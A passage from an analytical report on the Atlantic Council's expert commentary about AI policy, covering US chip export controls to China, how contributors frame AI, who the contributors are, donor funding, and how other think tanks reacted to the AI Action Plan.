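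The Atlantic Council's Fast Thinking email on the meeting, *Trump and Xi brokered a truce in the trade war*, reuses passages from four of the ten comments but none of the argument about chips. It includes part of Lipsky's comment but leaves out the lines on chip controls.

### The H200 decision and the Beijing summit

Trump loosened the controls on 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned from sale to China, but far more powerful than the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there.

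The administration moved to ban sales of the H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them in July in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A Chinese regulator then told companies there not to buy the chip.

The last Experts React edition the Atlantic Council listed for 2025 was about Trump's National Security Strategy and came out three days before the H200 decision. The Council covered that decision in an article by Tess deBlanc-Knowles, dated 10 December and filed under its new Dispatches heading.

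By deBlanc-Knowles's account, the administration argued that the sales would keep Chinese AI running on American hardware and take revenue away from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. But the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* put the US share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent in mid-2025 and China's at 14 percent. DeBlanc-Knowles saw computing power as the one clear advantage the United States had left, because China already had the talent, the data, more electricity and models that rivaled the best American ones. Chinese companies could link many H200s together to approach the performance of Blackwell systems, at a higher price, and then train better models and sell cloud services abroad in competition with American firms. The buyers would drop Nvidia anyway once Chinese factories caught up.

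Mark warned of pressure to loosen the controls, and the administration did loosen them, though it had its own economic reasons and Nvidia's lobbying may not have decided the matter. Mark's point about rapid Chinese progress is more doubtful. In the article, DeBlanc-Knowles cited estimates that China was five to fifteen years behind in chipmaking, and a US government estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, or 1 to 2 percent of American output. If those figures are roughly right, Washington gave up part of its advantage well before China could have eliminated it.

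In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule. It would judge applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers and required exporters to show that they could still meet American demand. These limits partly addressed another of deBlanc-Knowles's worries, that sales to China would leave American companies and universities short of chips.

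Roberts had therefore made the best prediction in the Busan edition. Lipsky's statement was accurate and properly hedged, but it was badly out of date after early December. Conklin's forecast was wrong about chips, because Washington relaxed its restrictions over the following months, although the cease-fire lasted at least until the two presidents met again.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In the Atlantic Council's Fast Thinking issue *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026), Kenton Thibaut discussed reports that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. Thibaut doubted that all the sales would happen, because Beijing seemed willing to accept weaker Chinese chips for a while to escape dependence on American ones. Beijing reportedly didn't even raise the export controls at the summit.

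This complicates Roberts's view that looser controls would be a huge win for Beijing. The debate had been more about whether to sell H200s than whether China would buy them. If Chinese companies buy few, the damage that deBlanc-Knowles feared will be smaller, but so will the revenue and influence that Trump's supporters expected.

Hart had predicted in October that Beijing would use Trump's planned visit to press for new concessions. After the summit, Hart thought Trump had made this easier by bringing so many business leaders and seeming desperate for deals. Matthew Kroenig of the Scowcroft Center, who had expected relations to get worse before they got better, was content that there had been no breakthrough, since the only ones he could imagine were impossible or undesirable.

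Lipsky said that Trump and Xi were due to meet three more times in 2026, around the time the Busan truce was to expire, and that the harder conversations might wait until then.

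## How do the Council's security outlook, contributors and funders shape the series?

The Atlantic Council exists to promote US leadership alongside allies, and its experts often use a national-security framing, judging an AI policy mainly by its effect on the power and safety of the United States and its allies. But outside the edition on the Trump–Xi meeting in Busan, two-thirds of the comments were mainly about something else, most often whether a policy would work in practice.

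### What the comments are about

The table covers all 37 comments in four editions. Each comment counts once, under the subject of its headline and most of its text. Passing mentions of other subjects don't count. A comment's opinion doesn't affect its placement, so one that attacks the idea of an AI race goes in the same column as one that welcomes it.

| Edition | Comments | US leadership, allies or China | Rights or consumer harm | Severe accidents or loss of human control | Other |
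|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| EU AI Act | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AI Action Plan | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Busan meeting | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The comments in the Busan row were almost bound to be about China, because the Atlantic Council was covering a meeting with China's president. Excluding that row, nine of 27 comments are about US leadership, allies or China. Brookie, Herr and colleagues made six of those nine in response to the AI Action Plan. The administration had presented that plan as a way to win a race, so the contributors were partly adopting its framing.

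In the Atlantic Council's edition on Biden's order, Trisha Ray and Ramayya Krishnan wrote mainly about allies and US leadership, while Rachel Gillum and Steven Tiell wrote about discrimination, deception and rights. In the edition on the EU AI Act, Konstantinos Komaitis and Kenneth Propp wrote about rights, while Frances Burwell wrote about leadership and contrasted democracies with China.

Another reader might classify three or four of these comments differently. For example, Burwell's began with human rights, and Esteban Ponce de León's, counted under "other", included a passage on Chinese models.

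The count of zero is more reliable, since nobody in the four editions wrote about an AI system escaping human control. Maia Hamin came closest in 2023, when she called for tests of models connected to tools that let them run code or act on their own. She said her concern was cybersecurity, though such tests could also reveal other dangers.

The leadership column also overstates how much the series frames AI as a national-security issue, since a contributor can discuss allies without caring much about power. Ray's 2023 comment, for example, recommended that Washington support UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Of the six comments on the Action Plan, only the two that Nitansha Bansal wrote or co-wrote were mainly favorable. The other four contributors, Trey Herr, Raul Brens, Mark Scott and Ray, each objected to the race or to how the plan treated allies.

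In the Atlantic Council's June 2026 edition, which falls outside this count, series contributor Tiell criticized the framing, calling Trump's new order "almost entirely security-focused" and asking how agencies should use AI responsibly in areas such as medical care and deciding who receives benefits. Kit Conklin warned in the same edition that adversaries could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, which is a severe risk but still one of people misusing AI.

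### Who the contributors are

Thirty people signed the 37 comments. The next table groups the signers by their main Council center and lists the former government posts and outside employers named in their biographical lines.

| Council center | People | Former US government posts | Outside employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Forensic Research Lab and Cyber Statecraft Initiative | 10 | Jackson (State Department) | Gillum (Salesforce), Campbell (an Australian space consortium), Komaitis (Lisbon Council), Herr (American University) |
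| GeoTech Center | 6 | Whitman (National Science Foundation and White House) | Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon University), Tiell (employer not named) |
| GeoEconomics Center | 4 | None given | None given |
| Europe Center | 3 | Propp (US Mission to the EU) | Burwell (McLarty Associates) |
| Scowcroft Center | 3 | Guenov (Defense Department) | None given |
| Global China Hub | 2 | None given | None given |
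| Global Energy Center | 2 | None given | None given |

The government column gives minimum figures, because the lines are short and uneven. Josh Lipsky and Jeremy Mark also list time at the International Monetary Fund, which isn't a US agency.

An outside job can give a contributor a stake in the policy, and Gillum's is the clearest example. As a vice president at Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products, she welcomed easier immigration for AI workers and noted that the private sector strongly supported it. She also wanted agencies to have enough staff to enforce anti-discrimination law against AI developers, which is harder to explain as lobbying for her employer. Burwell's biographical line lists her job at McLarty Associates, a consultancy, but doesn't show whether any client had an interest in the EU AI Act.

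Everyone on the list holds some kind of Council post, which limits the pool of contributors before an event happens. No biographical line mentions a job at a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a trade union, a civil rights group or a Chinese institution. None describes its author as an AI safety researcher either, which is probably the simplest explanation for the zero in the first table.

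### Five institutes on one plan

Several think tanks published group reactions to the AI Action Plan within about a week, which makes it useful for comparison. Experts discussed uncontrolled AI in two of these reactions, so neither the event nor the short format prevented such discussion.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on advanced AI, went furthest. Its researchers expected AI to continue toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do most intellectual work. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien wrote in the IAPS collection that Washington, in focusing on beating China, played down a competitor the two countries might share, AI systems operating outside anyone's control. They suggested both countries could agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language. Their colleague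 Oscar Delaney wanted legal protection for whistleblowers because the most advanced American models may be ones that companies use internally and haven't released.

IAPS was also tough on China. Onni Aarne urged the administration not to strengthen the Chinese AI industry and supported technology for checking where exported chips end up. A national-security framing therefore doesn't exclude worry about loss of control, which Guest and O'Brien presented as a national-security problem.

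In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) collection, Sebastian Mallaby argued that the administration was putting speed and competition ahead of reducing risk, including from AI "misaligned with human interests". The contributors were Brandt, Duffy and Doshi, who also wrote *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, and four other experts. On weapons, Erin Dumbacher wanted AI kept out of the strategic early-warning systems that detect a nuclear attack. Jessica Brandt asked what happens after a government test finds that a model is dangerous, since companies have no shared standard for which safeguards are enough.

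Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) raised very different concerns. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier discussed racial bias in mortgage lending, and Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee discussed artists' copyright. Ivan Lopez opposed rushing AI into hospitals, citing a review in which only 5 percent of studies of language models used data from real patient care. Sorelle Friedler objected to the government deciding what counts as truthful AI output. None of the fourteen comments was about losing control of AI.

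CSIS's subjects were closest to the Council's, but its experts paid more attention to domestic costs. In CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration’s Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025), Leslie Abrahams warned that households could end up paying for data centers' electricity, and Philip Luck thought the plan offered displaced workers too little help. James Lewis praised the plan for not obsessing over AI risks he called "often imaginary". Carol Kuntz in effect disagreed and warned about errors in AI systems, especially in war.

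| Institute | Signed comments | Main concerns | Severe or uncontrolled AI | Little or nothing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 9 | Allies, the race, exports, energy | Not discussed | Consumer harm, copyright |
| CSIS | 11 | Carrying out the plan, exports, workers, electricity bills | Lewis dismissive, Kuntz worried about errors in war | Privacy, copyright |
| CFR | 7 | China, allies, military use, open models | Misaligned AI, weapons, risk thresholds | Discrimination, copyright |
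| Brookings | 14 | Bias, speech, health care, copyright, research cuts | Not discussed | Chip controls |
| IAPS | 24, mostly very short | Security, testing, chip smuggling | Loss of control, internal models | Discrimination, consumer harm |

The Council's security outlook doesn't explain well why it left out loss of control, because Brookings, with a mostly domestic agenda, left it out too. The outlook does seem to explain the lack of comments on consumers. A reader who used only the Council's edition would have missed most of the argument about what the plan meant for patients, borrowers and artists.

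### The AI commission's position

The Council says it takes no institutional positions, so its AI commission's work is the nearest thing to a Council view on AI. At the launch in November 2025, the Atlantic Council (2025) called the commission its "flagship initiative to shape the global AI agenda". The final report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), came out on 1 June 2026 with a warning not to attribute its findings to any single commissioner or institution.

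Thirteen of the nineteen commissioners worked for technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gillum represented Salesforce. Three others came from the Council, and one from the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet.

The commission reached seven overall findings:

- The United States can't compete well unless its public trusts AI.
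- Getting AI into use matters as much as inventing it.
- Energy, skills, chips and data need one joined-up strategy.
- New models have changed cybersecurity and require urgent cooperation between companies and government.
- American strength grows with that of its allies.
- Strategy has to outlast a single administration.
- The country needs a scorecard to measure its progress.

The commission framed AI as a national-security issue. It wanted the United States to keep its lead, partly to gain time to strengthen cyber defenses. It treated public trust as necessary for competing and cited a poll in which 60 percent of Americans somewhat or fully distrusted AI. It also recommended federal rules on risk levels, transparency and incident reporting, but warned that badly designed federal law could override state protections for civil rights.

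The report has only one paragraph on the risks of frontier models and AGI. In it, the commission discussed AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. It didn't explain how people might lose control of such systems or what to do if they did. In a later finding, the commission recommended better tests and international cooperation, partly because major failures could set the AI industry "back by years".

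Contributors' comments match the commission's position best on allies. In 2025, Scott predicted friction over American exports. A year later, Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, called for coalitions, compatible standards and shared public institutions. That chapter is part of the commission's report, so the match partly reflects Scott's own role in writing it. Brookie, Ray, Brens and Joseph Webster also wrote chapters. The proposed scorecard addresses Ananya Kumar and Bansal's 2025 complaint that the AI race had no common scoreboard. It doesn't address Herr's question about where the race is going, although the commission did criticize a narrow focus on the race to AGI.

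The match is weaker on chips. Tess deBlanc-Knowles argued in December 2025 against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The report she co-edited six months later only notes that the sales "sparked substantial debate" and calls for export controls that work "without undermining the commercial viability of US companies". Nvidia and its competitor AMD had seats on the commission, which may have softened the language, but any group of nineteen people looking for common ground might have produced similar wording.

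### Donors, critics and the independence policy

The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists cash the Council received in 2025, the year the series published its editions on the AI Action Plan and Busan. The donors selected here have the clearest interest in defense or AI policy.

| Amount | Governments | Defense companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | United Arab Emirates, US Defense and State Departments | None | None |
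| $500,000–$999,999 | United Kingdom, Norway | Saab | Amazon Web Services |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Sweden, Taiwan, US Energy Department | Northrop Grumman, General Atomics | Google |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Canada, Denmark | Lockheed Martin, RTX | Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Saudi Arabia, NIST | Thales, Leonardo DRS | Nvidia, Palantir |

McLarty Associates, Burwell's employer, gave between $25,000 and $49,999. Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce aren't named in the donor list. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds a lot of AI safety research, is in the top band, though the list doesn't include the purpose of its donation. NIST is also a donor, and Council experts regularly recommend giving it more work on AI.

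The relevant donor list for the two 2023 editions is the one for 2023, not 2025. Meta gave at least $1 million that year and Google between $500,000 and $999,999, according to the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024). Both companies had a direct interest in Biden's order and the EU AI Act. Other think tanks also take such money. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon in the $500,000–$999,999 band, and CSIS's *Our Donors* has separate categories for companies and for US and allied governments.

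The most persistent critic is the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for military restraint and runs a public database of think tank funding. When the database launched in 2025, Quincy's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, ranked the Council first for foreign government money, with $20.8 million over five years. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) listed the Council among the three think tanks that received the most money from Pentagon contractors, and suggested that such money "might explain" why many institutions backed the war with Iran.

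In 2014 The New York Times reported that some scholars at Washington research groups had felt pressure to reach conclusions friendly to the governments paying for their work. In 2021 the Council faced a dispute over donor money behind a paper on Russia policy. Fred Kempe, its chief executive, told Politico that the criticism was "an outrageous charge" and that the Council accepts funding only if it keeps its intellectual independence.

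The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires donors to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions of work they fund. Under the policy, publications represent their authors' views, and annual reports disclose funding sources. According to the Council's statement on donors, it includes the condition on editorial control in a written acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more, and a board committee vets money from foreign governments.

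These measures protect against a donor editing a text, but they leave some gaps. The 2025 list includes five anonymous entries of at least $250,000 each, although the Council says it generally refuses anonymous gifts and makes exceptions for individuals. None of the four editions names relevant donors beside the comments, so readers have to find the list and pick the right year. Readers also can't tell from the policy whether staff avoid subjects that might annoy a donor, or which experts they choose not to ask.

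So there is good evidence of possible conflicts of interest, but none that money changed a comment on AI. The cases raised by Quincy, The New York Times and Politico concerned other subjects. The comments on chips even suggest that donors did not influence them, since Mark and Dexter Tiff Roberts both wrote critically about looser chip controls in the Busan edition although Nvidia was a donor in 2025.

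Disagreement among contributors is further, though limited, evidence against a uniform line. Herr doubted the AI race and Brens rejected leadership through dominance, but both still asked what would serve the United States and its alliances. Komaitis, on police surveillance, and Tiell, on people's rights, moved further from that question. Their comments show that the Council will publish civil-liberties arguments, though no contributor made one the main point of a comment on the AI Action Plan.
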